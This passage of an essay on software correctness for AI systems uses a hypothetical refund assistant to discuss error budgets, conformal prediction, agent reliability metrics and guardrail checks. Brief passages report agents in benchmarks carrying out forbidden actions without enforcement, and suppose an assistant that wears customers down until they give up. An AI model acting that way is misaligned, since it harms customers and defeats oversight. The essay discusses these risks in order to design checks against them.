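Once confidence comes in degrees, someone has to decide how much is enough. Raz and Shaw (2000) observed that researchers had studied high-assurance software extensively but had paid little attention to how good everyday software must be or how to tell whether it is "sufficiently correct". In *Helping Everyday Users Establish Confidence for Everyday Applications*, Shaw (2007) similarly complained that software engineering gave people who combine information and calculations from several applications little help in deciding whether the result was dependable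 enough.

Shaw (2021) describes Frieda, who keeps track of her department's budget. Every year she adapts the company's new spreadsheet to her department, tries some current numbers and looks over the results. She has no specification to prove the spreadsheet against. Shaw uses Herbert Simon's word "satisfice" for this kind of work. It means to stop once the result is good enough for the task.

How good software has to be depends on what happens when it fails. Shaw, in *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, calls this "scaling cost to consequence" and traces the idea to a paper from 2000. A later chart plots applications by the severity of the consequences if the software fails and by the degree of human oversight, which is how likely someone is to notice a problem and step in before it does serious harm.

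Kang and Shaw use the chart to argue that proof is worth the effort where the consequences of failure are severe and oversight is low. An automatic braking system would belong in that corner. In the opposite corner, where failures do little harm and people are watching, developers can tolerate the error rates of generative AI. A tool that suggests titles to a writer would belong there. Many applications fall between these corners. A program that recommends doses to a pharmacist could do great harm, but the pharmacist may catch its mistakes. A spam filter runs unwatched, but it usually loses nothing important. Kang and Shaw's rule of thumb is to prevent failures when the consequences are severe, and to detect and fix them when the consequences are minor.

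Applications can also move across the chart. The shop might begin by having the assistant draft replies for staff to read and send. If that goes well, it might let the assistant pay refunds below £20 by itself, and a few months later all refunds. Even if the model and its error rate stay the same, a mistake that staff would once have deleted can now send money to the wrong person. Shaw warns about this "creeping automation" because it often happens without any review of whether the software needs better validation. Shaw considers autonomous software released among the public the most serious case, above all fully autonomous vehicles.

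The oversight axis is harder to use than it looks. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that AI agents require more than a human in the loop. According to a primer on the Social Science Research Council's website, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, effective oversight requires that people know what the system can and cannot do, see enough of its actions, have meaningful control over them, and intervene in time. An employee who approves refunds without seeing the order records would fail the second condition, even if the shop's procedures described every decision as human-approved.

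Kang and Shaw suggest that a business could use AI to answer frequent customer queries, with a human operator on standby for unsatisfactory results. If the assistant handles refunds, a customer it wrongly refuses may complain, and the operator can then correct the mistake, but a customer who receives £40 by mistake has little reason to report it. The assistant therefore has some oversight for wrongful refusals and almost none for wrongful payments, so it doesn't have a single place on the chart.

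### From a need to working code

Testers can find every component in order and still have a system that fails the people it was meant for. To explain how, Shaw separates four things. The need is what people actually want, in its full context, and the requirement is their written stand-in for it. The system is what the developers build, and the components are its parts. The system and each component also have specifications. Developers need separate evidence for each of the following links:

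| Link | What the refund shop would ask |
|---|---|
| Need to requirement | Does "customers who are owed money get it" capture what people want? |
| Requirement to system specification | Does a 30-day limit, counted from the courier's delivery date, carry out that requirement? |
| System specification to system | Does the whole assistant, including its model and data, apply the limit? |
| Component specification to component | Does the refund calculator return the right amount? |

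Shaw uses "fitness for purpose" both for the link between need and requirement and for the whole chain from need to running system. Proof works best on components. The link between the requirement and the system specification is particularly hard to check because checking it requires knowledge of both the world and the machine, a distinction Shaw borrows from Jackson.

In 1986, Nancy Leveson described a chemical reactor that shows what can go wrong there. Shaw simplifies the story. The computer was required to leave all controlled variables unchanged if a fault occurred. The engineers meant conditions in the reactor, such as temperature and pressure. The programmers thought "controlled variables" meant the values their software set, such as the position of a valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened a valve to add more catalyst. The software left the valve as it was, as the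 programmers had intended, and the reactor overheated.

Shaw uses the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 to argue that a system includes data as well as code. A flawed configuration file disrupted hospitals, banks and airlines, and estimates of the damage exceeded $5 billion. Customers were running the code with a new file, and months of good results with earlier files were poor evidence that this combination would work. CrowdStrike identified the flaw and distributed a repair within hours, but people had to restart many machines by hand, so the disruption lasted days. Fixing problems only after they are detected is a poor policy when recovery is this slow.

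The outage is good evidence against relying on old tests of the code, but weaker evidence against relying on proof. A Hoare-style proof covers every input that satisfies the precondition, and a configuration file is an input. A proof that the code would not crash on any file, however malformed, would have ruled out this crash. Somebody would still have had to check the data, because a well-formed file could make the software block the wrong programs.

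The refund assistant depends on data in the same way. If an employee updates the policy text that the model reads and types "300 days" instead of "30 days", the shop will start paying refunds it doesn't owe, even though nobody has changed the code or the model.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The link between need and requirement is weak partly because people leave out things they know. Shaw distinguishes between implicit context, which someone could in principle infer from other information, and tacit context, which nobody has documented and people often cannot put into words. Shaw once visited a chemical processing company that had just moved its monitoring into a central control room. The company had less control over the plant than it expected because its experienced operators could no longer walk around and anticipate problems from a new smell or a change of sound.

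Software has its own undocumented dependencies. Lewis Binns, whose software measures wafers in semiconductor factories, changed some data that the software collected for internal use. Other teams complained because they had come to rely on this data, although nobody had published it. Even fixing a bug could make results wrong in the other direction if other teams had already compensated for it.

According to Shaw, language models can learn only from the "digital shadows" of the world, the part recorded in their training data. This seems right for the plant operators' sense of smell, since even a better model cannot use a fact that was never recorded. The claim is less convincing for implicit context. Suppose the shop's staff all know that one courier marks parcels as delivered a day early, but nobody has written this down. A model given a year of complaints might well infer it. The shop could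 also just give the model this information, once somebody realised that it was needed.

### From fitness to trustworthiness

Kang and Shaw argue that being "good enough" does not suffice for software embedded in a social context, because the intent behind the software may be wrong. A model whose results are consistent with its training data is arguably correct, but if that data records biased decisions, the model can reproduce them and so be unacceptable for making fair ones.

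Suppose the refund shop lets staff decide whether to accept late returns and trains its assistant on five years of their decisions. Among customers with equally good excuses, staff accepted returns from 60% of those who wrote fluent English but only 30% of those who didn't. An assistant that copied these decisions exactly would score 100% when tested against the old records, but it would be just as unfair as the staff were.

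Shaw pointed out in 2021 that conventional software had this problem too, and machine learning only brought it to wider attention. Shaw asked whether "correct" should mean reproducing the observed data accurately, mostly seeming right, or meeting some higher standard that rules out biased outcomes.

Kang and Shaw call the higher standard trustworthiness. They take its elements from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose list includes reliability, safety, privacy, accountability and fairness. Developers can measure some of these, but others depend on how users perceive the system, so the same system may be trustworthy in one setting and not in another. However, users' perceptions may be wrong, since customers might well trust a courteous assistant that regularly paid them too little.

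"Fit for purpose" leaves open whose purpose counts, and the step to trustworthiness answers that question. If a shop wanted to pay out as little as possible, an assistant that wore customers down until they gave up would be fit for the shop's purpose, but not for the customers'. One could treat trustworthiness as fitness for the needs of everyone the system affects, though these needs can conflict, and neither the chart nor the credentials settle whose should take priority.

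### Is "good enough" too easy?

Shaw addresses the risk that "good enough" becomes an excuse for poor work by arguing that giving up on full correctness creates a new obligation. For each application, developers must decide how much confidence each important property requires, and then achieve it. Shaw thinks developers now mostly ignore the fact that full correctness is impractical.

Such an obligation can be demanding. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says developers must state explicitly what they claim, because no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions. It treats software as "guilty until proven innocent", so developers have to convince a certifier or regulator that their system is dependable. Shaw's proposal includes no such outside judge, so the people who decide how much confidence is enough will often be those who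 would have to pay for more.

Seemann's reporting team, whose double counting went unnoticed for months, shows the danger. The team planned to fix bugs after release, which is Kang and Shaw's rule for software whose failures do little harm, but its reports were too important for that rule. Shaw could fairly reply that the team had misplaced its software on the chart, but a team can't discover such a mistake from the chart.

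Fitness is also hard to measure. Shaw's 2021 paper describes a set of Python scripts that chemists used to analyse data. The scripts gave correct results on some operating systems but were off by nearly 1% on others, because they depended on the order in which the operating system listed files. The error cast doubt on more than 150 published studies. Scientists often check software of this kind by seeing whether intermediate results are plausible, as Frieda does with her budget, but a number that is 1% off usually is plausible. A specification requiring the same result for any order of files would have exposed the problem, but its author would have had to realise that the order could matter.

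Meyer and Seemann would keep a stricter standard for much of the software that Shaw would accept as good enough. They disagree with Shaw mainly about the default for ordinary business systems, because Kang and Shaw still equate fitness with classical correctness in critical systems where proof is the best way to establish it. Meyer would often ask for proof in ordinary business systems, while Shaw would reserve it for critical parts of critical software and decide separately about everything else.

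Shaw's default rests partly on the cost of formal methods, which has fallen. In 2024 Kang and Shaw wrote that formal specifications were costly and that proofs could be very expensive. Language models can now write many of those proofs, so Shaw's preference for cost-effective methods should lead to proof more often than it did in 2024. The saving on a specification is smaller, because people still have to agree on what it should require.

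### Choosing what to check

In Shaw's method, the designer selects the properties that matter, decides how much confidence each one needs, and then looks for the most cost-effective set of techniques that will provide it. The designer can work out how much confidence a given budget can provide or how much the required confidence will cost. Either way, comparing techniques takes information that software engineers don't have in one place. Shaw proposes a "field guide" to assurance techniques that would record what each one can check, what skill and information it needs, what it costs, and how much confidence its results deserve. Nobody has written it yet, and Shaw leaves how to choose among the techniques as an open problem.

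The refund shop can still make some of these decisions with ordinary arithmetic. A proof or a simple payment check can enforce the limit on refunds at little cost. The shop might judge the tone of the replies by just releasing the assistant and asking customers what they think. To look for bias, it could compare how the assistant treats similar requests in fluent and broken English.

Checking the decisions themselves is more expensive. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 emails a month and makes the wrong decision on 1% of them, and each mistake costs £40 on average. The mistakes cost £4,000 a month. If an employee on £15 an hour spends two minutes checking each decision, checking them all takes 333 hours and costs £5,000, which is more than it could save. But suppose 300 of the emails concern purchases averaging £300. At the same error rate, those emails produce three mistakes a month,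 which cost £900 if the shop loses the full price each time. Checking them takes ten hours and costs £150. The shop should therefore check the expensive purchases and leave the rest unchecked, provided the employee catches most of the mistakes.

That calculation treats £40 wrongly withheld from a customer as equivalent to £40 wrongly paid out, although the shop may never bear the first loss. It also depends heavily on the 1% error rate. At 3%, the mistakes would cost £12,000 a month, and a careful check of every email would be worth £5,000. The check would break even at 1.25%, so the shop needs a fairly accurate estimate of its assistant's error rate before it can decide what is good enough.

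## Correct means meeting a stated failure rate

Under a third account of correctness, a component is correct if its failure rate over a stated kind of use stays within a limit set in advance. Some practitioners already think this way. An interview study, *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), describes a form of trust that treats correctness as "a bounded stochastic property", meaning a matter of chance with a limit on it.

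### From failure-free hours to error budgets

Engineers quantified software failure long before language models existed. In *Software Reliability Modeling*, John Musa of Bell Labs defined reliability as the probability that a program will run without a software failure for a specified time in a specified environment. A failure was an unacceptable departure from proper operation, and the customer had to define "unacceptable". Musa reported that agreeing on what counted as a failure also got customers and developers talking to each other.

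Probability applies even to a conventional program, which usually does the same thing whenever it gets the same input. Rushby, in *What Is Software Assurance?*, explains that a bug causes a failure every time the program meets the circumstances that trigger it, but those circumstances occur at random. The same program can therefore be reliable in one office and unreliable in another. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, use the term operational profile for the inputs a program receives and how often it receives each one. Testers then choose test cases in the same proportions. A generative component adds randomness of its own, but testers can still count its failures over a sample.

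Musa's definition needs a stated length of time. Musa and Ackerman's example is a probability of at least 0.995 of running for 1,000 processor hours without failure. If failures arrive at a constant average rate λ, the probability of none in time t is e^(−λt), so this example allows about one failure in 200,000 hours. Over 10,000 hours, the probability of no failure drops to 95%. For a busy service, the probability of no failures soon becomes useless as a measure. An assistant that answers 333 emails a day and gets 1% of them wrong will have a day without errors about once a month.

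Web companies therefore measure the proportion of failures instead. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends dividing the number of good events, such as successful requests, by the total. The target for that proportion is called a service-level objective, and the failures it permits are the error budget. In *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a game service has a 99.9% target and receives a million requests in four weeks, so its budget is 1,000 errors.

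Suppose the service makes 600 errors in the first three weeks, and then a faulty release causes 500 more, putting it 100 over budget. Under Thurgood's policy, the team must halt all changes, except security fixes and the most urgent repairs, until the latest four weeks are back within the target. The team must also investigate the faulty release, because that single incident used more than 20% of the budget. Halting changes makes sense because changes cause roughly 70% of the company's outages. Musa had similarly suggested using a reliability objective to decide when a team may change its software.

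Google argues that 100% reliability is the wrong target. Each further step towards it costs more and helps customers less, since other systems between them and the service also fail. A team that had to avoid every failure could also never update anything. These are good reasons to tolerate a web page that sometimes fails to load, since the customer can see the failure and try again, but they are weaker when the failure is a wrong answer, because a customer who gets a courteous but mistaken refusal may believe it.

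The freeze may not work so well for generative components either. The shop can stop changing its own software, but that doesn't stop the supplier from replacing the model. The shop would need the right to keep using the old version.

### The five parts of a target

A failure rate becomes a specification once people say what it is a rate of. Let D be the population of inputs, with each input as common as it is in use, and let A(x, y) be 1 if output y is acceptable for input x and 0 if it isn't. The probability reading of "correct", averaged over all inputs, then becomes

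Pr[A(x, y) = 0] ≤ ε

when x comes from D and the component produces y. Nobody can observe this probability directly, so the specification must also state how confident people need to be that the component meets the limit, and over what period the limit applies. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, present a programming language for writing such probabilistic specifications. A Lumos program draws prompts at random from a defined population, and a statistical method turns the number of acceptable responses into a range for the true rate, at a confidence such as 95%.

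The full target has five parts: the population of inputs, the acceptance criterion, the limit ε, the required confidence and the time window. Musa and Ackerman's example from 1989 already had all five. People who quote an accuracy figure today often leave some of them out.

Without a specified population, nobody can tell whether the test was easy. Suppose 95% of the shop's emails are simple, and the assistant fails on 0.2% of those and 16% of the complicated ones. Its overall failure rate is about 1%, but a supplier who tested only simple emails could truthfully report 0.2%. A test can also be harder than ordinary use. Chaudhary and colleagues found, with 95% confidence, that Qwen-3 (4B), a small model, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information, but their prompts were adversarial, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. More attempts at the same tasks cannot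 correct an unrepresentative mix, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

The acceptance criterion determines which failures anyone sees. In Google's worked example, a web request counts as successful unless the server returns an error code. By that criterion, an assistant that refused every refund would score 100% as long as the server returned no error codes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses a much better criterion for its 507 simulated business tasks. For a refund, the software checks that the order ends up in the right state, that the customer gets the right refund, and that the agent has changed no unrelated record. The agent can reach that result by any route, but it must pass every check. Many failed attempts ended without an error message after valid actions, so a lack of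 error messages was poor evidence of success.

Without a limit, a claim such as "highly accurate" can't turn out to be false. Stating the limit as a failure rate also helps. Gorman (2026) notes in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* that going from 90% to 99% reliability looks like a 9% improvement but cuts failures tenfold.

A stated failure rate needs a confidence level, because an assistant can score well on a test by luck. In the shop's March test, the assistant made 992 right decisions out of 1,000, which is above a 99% target. An assistant that failed on 1% of emails would do at least that well about one time in three. The March result supports a failure rate below 1.5% with 95% confidence, but not one below 1%. Showing that an assistant meets a stricter limit with the same confidence takes a larger test.

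If a failure limit has no time window, good months can offset a terrible one. The shop handles 120,000 emails a year, so a 1% limit over the year allows 1,200 failures. If the supplier's new model made 1,000 mistakes in one month and none in the other eleven, the assistant would meet the annual limit despite mishandling a tenth of that month's emails. Google recommends a rolling four-week window for most purposes.

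### Probably approximately correct

Shaw applies the phrase "probably approximately correct" to generative AI. The phrase has an exact meaning in the theory it comes from, which Valiant introduced in 1984 to study which rules a computer can learn efficiently from examples. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes an unknown rule f that gives each input a label, such as "dog" or "not a dog". A learning algorithm sees randomly chosen inputs with their labels, then produces its own rule, h.

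"Approximately correct" means h disagrees with f on at most a small proportion ε of new inputs. "Probably" means the algorithm produces such a rule with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, at least 95 in 100 runs of the algorithm, each on fresh examples, would yield a rule that is wrong on at most 1% of new inputs. The theory needs ε because the examples may not include some rare cases, and δ because the examples may, by chance, be very unusual.

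The guarantee applies only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. Servedio illustrates a change in distribution with an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

"Probably approximately correct" is an analogy when applied to a language model. Valiant's definition covers algorithms that learn a rule from a known class, where each input has one right label, and someone has to prove that the algorithm meets the definition. A model that writes letters to customers doesn't fit that description. Applying the term to its output guarantees nothing and leaves ε and δ unspecified. But both numbers can be used in testing, where ε is the highest failure rate the shop will accept and δ is the risk that a lucky sample misleads the shop.

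### Sets that contain the right answer

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee, but for a set of answers instead of a single one. Suppose the assistant sorts each email by the reason for the return: the product is faulty, the customer damaged it, or the customer no longer wants it. Staff label 99 past emails with the right reason. Each email's score is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right reason, so a high score means the model gave the right reason a low probability. If the shop can tolerate missing the right reason 10% of the time, it uses the 90th smallest score as its threshold.

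If the threshold is 0.8, the software keeps every reason that the model assigns a probability of at least 0.2 for a new email. For the blender that "sort of stopped", the model might assign 0.65 to faulty, 0.25 to damaged by the customer and 0.10 to no longer wanted. The set then contains the first two reasons, and an employee can choose between them.

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, state the general guarantee:

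Pr[Y ∈ C(X)] ≥ 1 − α

Here X is the new input, Y is its true answer, C(X) is the predicted set and α is the tolerated miss rate, which is 10% for the shop. The proof relies on exchangeability, which *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) explains as the assumption that reordering the data would not change their joint probability. If the 99 old emails and the new one are exchangeable, the new email's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right reason. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will produce large sets.

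If the shop labelled its emails in summer and a faulty batch of blenders arrives in autumn, the old and new emails are no longer exchangeable, so the guarantee does not hold for the new ones.

The shop could also misread the guarantee by assuming that the 90% applies to any group of emails, when it applies only to all emails together. For example, the shop might let the assistant decide by itself whenever the set contains only one reason. If that happens for half of all emails, and all the misses fall in that half, the assistant will be wrong about 20% of the emails it decides alone.

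The guarantee also doesn't hold for each kind of email, so the misses could include every email in Welsh. Tibshirani and colleagues show that, without further assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee the same coverage for every particular input only if its sets are uselessly large. The shop can still extend the guarantee to a group it names in advance, such as Welsh emails, by setting a separate threshold from labelled emails in that group. It would need at least nine of them, because with fewer the 90% guarantee forces the set to include every reason.

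This works for sorting emails because the shop can list the possible reasons. The shop would need another way to judge the wording of its replies, since it can't list every acceptable one.

### Two agents that both average 90%

An average also hides whether failures fall on the same tasks each time. Researchers who run agents several times on each task use two measures to find out. For code, where tests can pick out a working program, they often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then

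pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The results for each task are then averaged over all tasks.

Suppose two agents each face 100 tasks. Agent A always succeeds on 90 of them and always fails on the other 10. Agent B succeeds 90% of the time on every task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on one attempt | 90% | 90% |
| pass^5 | 90% | 59% |
| pass@5 | 90% | 99.999% |

Testers estimate these figures from a limited number of attempts. For each task, *τ-bench* estimates pass^k as the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. If agent B succeeds in nine of ten attempts at a task, half of the possible groups of five include the one failure, so the estimate for that task is 50%. On other tasks, it will by chance succeed in all ten attempts, and the estimate will be 100%. Over many tasks, the estimates average out to the true 59%.

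With one attempt per task, both agents would score about 90 out of 100 and look alike. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes the many papers that report only this average, often from a single run. Real agents can fall between the two extremes. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% on one attempt and had a pass^20 of 47.5%.

Which agent is better depends on what people can do about the failures. Agent B is better if something can reliably recognise a good result, because the agent can keep trying until it produces one. One practitioner in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* counts on this, saying that agents "can just iterate 100 times" until the result is within the margin of error. But the refund shop has no such check on its decisions. Agent A is better if staff can identify the ten kinds of task it fails on and handle those themselves, because it gets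 everything else right.

The difference is clearer when customers write in again. If agent A wrongly refuses an honest customer, it will refuse the same request every time, while agent B will probably grant it on the second attempt. But agent B is easier to cheat. Someone who sends it the same false claim five times has a 41% chance of getting paid at least once.

### Severe failures, small groups and changing use

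A failure rate counts a clumsy sentence and a £900 payment to a thief as one failure each. To separate such cases, the reliability engineers Musa and Ackerman recommend sorting failures into classes by severity. Course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology reproduce a table in which Musa gives each class its own limit. A failure that costs $1 may happen once an hour, and one that costs $1,000 only once in 1,000 hours. A failure that kills one or two people, listed at about $1 million, may happen only once in a million hours.

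Multiplying cost by frequency gives $1 an hour in each of these classes. The table therefore limits expected harm in each class separately, so a system can't make up for deadly failures by having very few cheap ones.

A combined score loses that protection. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) calculate a safety score by multiplying how often an agent breaks a rule by the average severity, from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one, and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that commits a minor violation on 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a serious violation on 1%. Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of their overall reliability average because an average would obscure rare catastrophes. Separate limits for each class, as in Musa's table, are safer still.

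Separate limits can also protect groups of customers. Google shows how to set different targets for different kinds of request or customer, although its example promises more to premium customers than to non-paying ones. A shop could use the same method to make sure that people who write in Welsh get decisions as good as everyone else's. Very small groups remain difficult because, as Google notes, a customer who makes only a few requests will appear to have either perfect or terrible service, largely by luck.

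*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each input x its own limit, ε(x), on how often the output that users see may be wrong. To stay within that limit, the system may decline to answer. The shop could then allow fewer mistakes for a laptop than for a mug. It would also need to limit how often the assistant declines, because the assistant could otherwise meet its error limits by passing every email to staff.

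The mix of emails can also change. If the shop has recorded separate failure rates for simple and complicated emails, it can predict how the new mix will affect the overall rate. For example, when the faulty batch of blenders raises the share of complicated emails from 5% to 10%, the overall rate goes from about 1% to 1.8%. But the shop can't predict the effect of customers learning from each other which wording gets a refund, because that also changes the failure rate within each kind of email.

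### A written target for the refund assistant

The shop might write its target like this:

| Part | Target |
|---|---|
| Population | All refund emails, in the mix in which customers send them |
| Acceptance criterion | The decision and amount follow the policy, no unrelated record changes, and the reply gives the true reason |
| Limit | Failures on at most 1% of all emails and 2% of emails in Welsh; mistakes of over £200 on at most 0.05% of all emails |
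| Confidence | 95% for each limit before release |
| Window | Every four weeks, with a new test whenever the model, its instructions or the policy changes |

Someone has to choose these numbers, and the customers affected by many of the mistakes may have no say in them. The March test would not be enough to release the assistant under this target.

Once the assistant is running, it has a budget of 100 failures for the 10,000 emails it handles in four weeks. A web service can count its failures automatically, but the shop will hear about only some of the assistant's. Staff could judge 500 randomly chosen emails in each four-week window, without seeing what the assistant decided. At two minutes each, that takes about 17 hours and costs £250. If they find 15 failures, the assistant is probably making about 300, three times its budget, and staff should approve every decision until the shop has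 fixed the problem. Only about five of the 500 emails would be in Welsh, so the shop has to sample Welsh emails separately.

Meeting the target doesn't make every decision right. A customer whom the assistant wrongly refuses is still owed £40 and needs a way to appeal, even if the assistant has made only half the errors the target allows.

The table sets no failure rate for refunds above the purchase price, because the payment check blocks them all. But a proved check might have a flaw, such as a mistaken specification. Rushby, drawing on joint work with Bev Littlewood, shows how to combine proof and testing in one estimate. The chance that software fails on a given occasion is at most the chance that it has any flaw, multiplied by the chance that it fails if it does have one. If the shop estimates these chances at one in 100 and one in 1,000 for its payment check, the check should let through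 a wrong payment at most once in 100,000 attempts. The calculation doesn't help with the language model, because the model is practically certain to have flaws. The first chance is then effectively 1, and the estimate depends entirely on testing.

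## Correct means kept within enforced limits

The refund shop's payment check blocks any refund above the purchase price, whatever the language model outputs. A fourth account of correctness applies this idea to the whole system. On this view, engineers decide which effects would be unacceptable and put ordinary software between the model and the outside world to prevent them. Nobody has to show that the model is right, or even usually right.

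### Acceptable instead of correct

The idea is older than language models. *Acceptability-Oriented Computing* (Rinard, 2003) proposed it for conventional programs. Rinard thought that trying to remove every error wastes effort and produces brittle software. He proposed that developers instead identify an acceptability envelope, the region a program must stay within for its users to tolerate it. They then add components that monitor the running program, step in when it is about to leave the envelope, and log what happened.

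A specification describes everything the program should do, while each property that defines the envelope only sets a minimum for one aspect of the program's behavior. The envelope is therefore usually larger than the acceptable set, and much easier to describe.

Rinard's example is a program that stores the network addresses of printers. Given a printer's name, it should return the right address, or 0 if the name isn't stored. Rinard enforces a weaker requirement, that every answer must be 0 or lie between the lowest and highest addresses that anyone has entered. In a version from *Building Resilient Systems Using Acceptability-Oriented Computing*, those addresses are 10 and 12, and a bug makes the program return 2 for a deleted name. A filter on the output changes the 2 to 0, which happens to be the right answer, but it would have let through an incorrect answer of 11.

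Changing the 2 to 0 is a repair, which lets the program carry on. Rinard's alternative is a safe exit, in which the system stops in a stable state and waits for someone to deal with the problem. The refund assistant makes a safe exit when it passes an email to an employee.

### Programs that ignore their own errors

A year later, Rinard, Cadar and colleagues tested an extreme form of repair in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*. Programs written in C sometimes read or write outside the block of memory they should be using, which can crash them or let an attacker take over. The group built a compiler that adds a check to each memory access, so that the program discards invalid writes, gets a made-up value for invalid reads, and keeps running. The made-up values run 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 3, 0, 1, 4 and so on, because programs read 0 and 1 most often, and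 the increasing third number may end a loop that is waiting for a particular value.

The group tried this on five widely used programs with known memory errors, comparing the new version of each with a standard version and one that stopped at the first error. In the email reader Pine, a single message with an odd sender field made both other versions quit before the user could read any mail. The new version cut the sender's name short in the list of messages, and everything else worked. The mail server Sendmail made a memory error every time it woke up to check for work, so the version that stopped at errors was useless. When the group attacked the web server Apache, the new version handled legitimate requests 5.7 times as fast as the version that stopped at errors, which kept having to restart processes.

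Researchers committed to correctness disliked the idea intensely. They believed that a program should stop when it detects an error, because producing no output is better than producing a wrong one. In a 2025 retrospective, *Research in Program Repair and Approximate Computing*, Rinard quotes an anonymous reviewer who called the idea "an abomination" that "if adopted would likely usher in a new dark age".

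The critics' concern was reasonable, because a made-up value can lead to a wrong result that looks right. The technique had failed completely in the group's first trials, on small programs with deliberately inserted errors. It worked on servers because they handle each request separately, so damage from one rarely reaches the next. Rinard and colleagues expected it to suit numerical programs less well, because one bad value can spread through a whole calculation. The 2003 paper also suggested that developers might become careless once something else was catching their mistakes. The five programs are good evidence that some software can survive its errors, but the group had chosen them because they contained the kind of errors the compiler could neutralise.

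### From memory errors to language models

In 2003, Rinard listed neural networks among the poorly understood components that enforced limits might make usable. Rinard's 2024 conference keynote, *Software Engineering Research in a World with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to language models. It recommends "behavioral regulation", often called guardrails, which means surrounding a model with mechanisms that control how it interacts with the rest of the system. It also recommends "asymmetrical engineering", which means putting most effort into the parts that must be reliable. The refund shop would work hard on its payment check and worry less about the model's prose.

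This approach is harder to apply to language models. An out-of-bounds write is an error in any program, so a compiler can detect it without knowing what the program is for, but a refund to the wrong person is a well-formed payment. Rinard writes in his retrospective that the group's later work on skipping faulty requests covered universal errors, such as dividing by zero, but not silent corruption of data. Most of a language model's mistakes are also silent, so somebody who knows the shop's business has to say which effects are unacceptable.

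### The deterministic envelope

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, proposed in October 2026 a way to decide where such limits should go. Their "deterministic envelope" is a stretch of a process in which a model may behave differently from run to run, followed by a fixed rule that decides whether its result counts. They apply it to software development, but it fits the refund shop too:

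1. **Starting state.** The process begins from information the shop has accepted: the email, the order record and the current policy. The shop also records the model's version, instructions and settings.
2. **Variation space.** The model may look things up in any order, change its mind and draft several replies. Nothing it produces has any effect yet.
3. **Equivalence criteria.** Before the run, the designers choose which properties of a result matter to whatever happens next. A function π keeps those properties and drops the rest, and two results y and y′ are equivalent if π(y) = π(y′). The shop might keep the customer, order, decision, amount and reason, and drop the wording.
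4. **Exit conditions.** Also before the run, the designers list the conditions that π(y) must meet. The model has no way to change them.
5. **Exit check.** Software or a person compares π(y) with the conditions. If it meets them all, the result takes effect: the shop pays the refund, sends the reply and updates the order. If it doesn't, the order stays as it was.

In the worked example by Mandl and colleagues, a coding agent has to make a payment system reject invalid international bank account numbers (IBANs). In the first run, the agent writes the validation code itself and meets all seven exit conditions. In the second, it uses an outside library that isn't on the approved list, so the check rejects its work even though the code may function perfectly. In the third, it writes code that is equivalent to the first version but organised differently, and the check accepts it.

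But the requirement doesn't specify whether the system should accept IBANs typed in lowercase. One run could produce code that accepts them and another could produce code that rejects them, and both would pass. Mandl and colleagues concede that their model is "only as good as that projection", meaning the function π. If the shop's π ignores wording, an insulting refusal is equivalent to a polite one. If π keeps every word, every difference between drafts counts, and there is little point in letting the model vary. Mandl and colleagues offer no general method for deriving π from requirements and have not tested the envelope empirically.

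The exit check has to come before any effect that people can't undo. Mandl and colleagues suggest different treatment depending on how easily someone can check a result and reverse it:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | Plenty of freedom, automatic acceptance | Accept, then review all or a sample |
| **Irreversible** | Little freedom, strict check first | Human approval, or no model |

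A bank transfer to a stranger is hard to reverse, but software can easily check the account number first. It is harder to check whether a shop was wrong to refuse a customer's request. The shop can reverse a wrong refusal, but usually only if the customer complains.

### Checks that need no right answer

An exit check is most useful when it doesn't depend on knowing the right decision. The simplest kind is a hard limit, like the shop's cap on refunds. Another kind compares the output with a database, for example to confirm that the order belongs to the customer who wrote the email and that the shop hasn't already refunded it. Software can check all of this without determining whether the blender is faulty.

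*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested such checks on five small and medium-sized models doing simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company. The software checks each action before it happens, and one of its rules is that an order must belong to the customer. It relies on the company's records, not the model's claims, so an agent can't get past it by asserting that the customer has agreed. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without the software and none with it. The design guarantees that no forbidden action is carried out if the records are accurate and every action goes through the check.

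*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a tool that turns a company's written policy into fixed checks. With the checks added, the share of record-changing actions that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks. The checks cover only actions, so an assistant could still promise a customer £60 in its reply while the payment software correctly pays £40.

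Metamorphic relations, which compare a program's outputs for related inputs, can reveal some errors in judgment as well. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a relation, for two inputs, as

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

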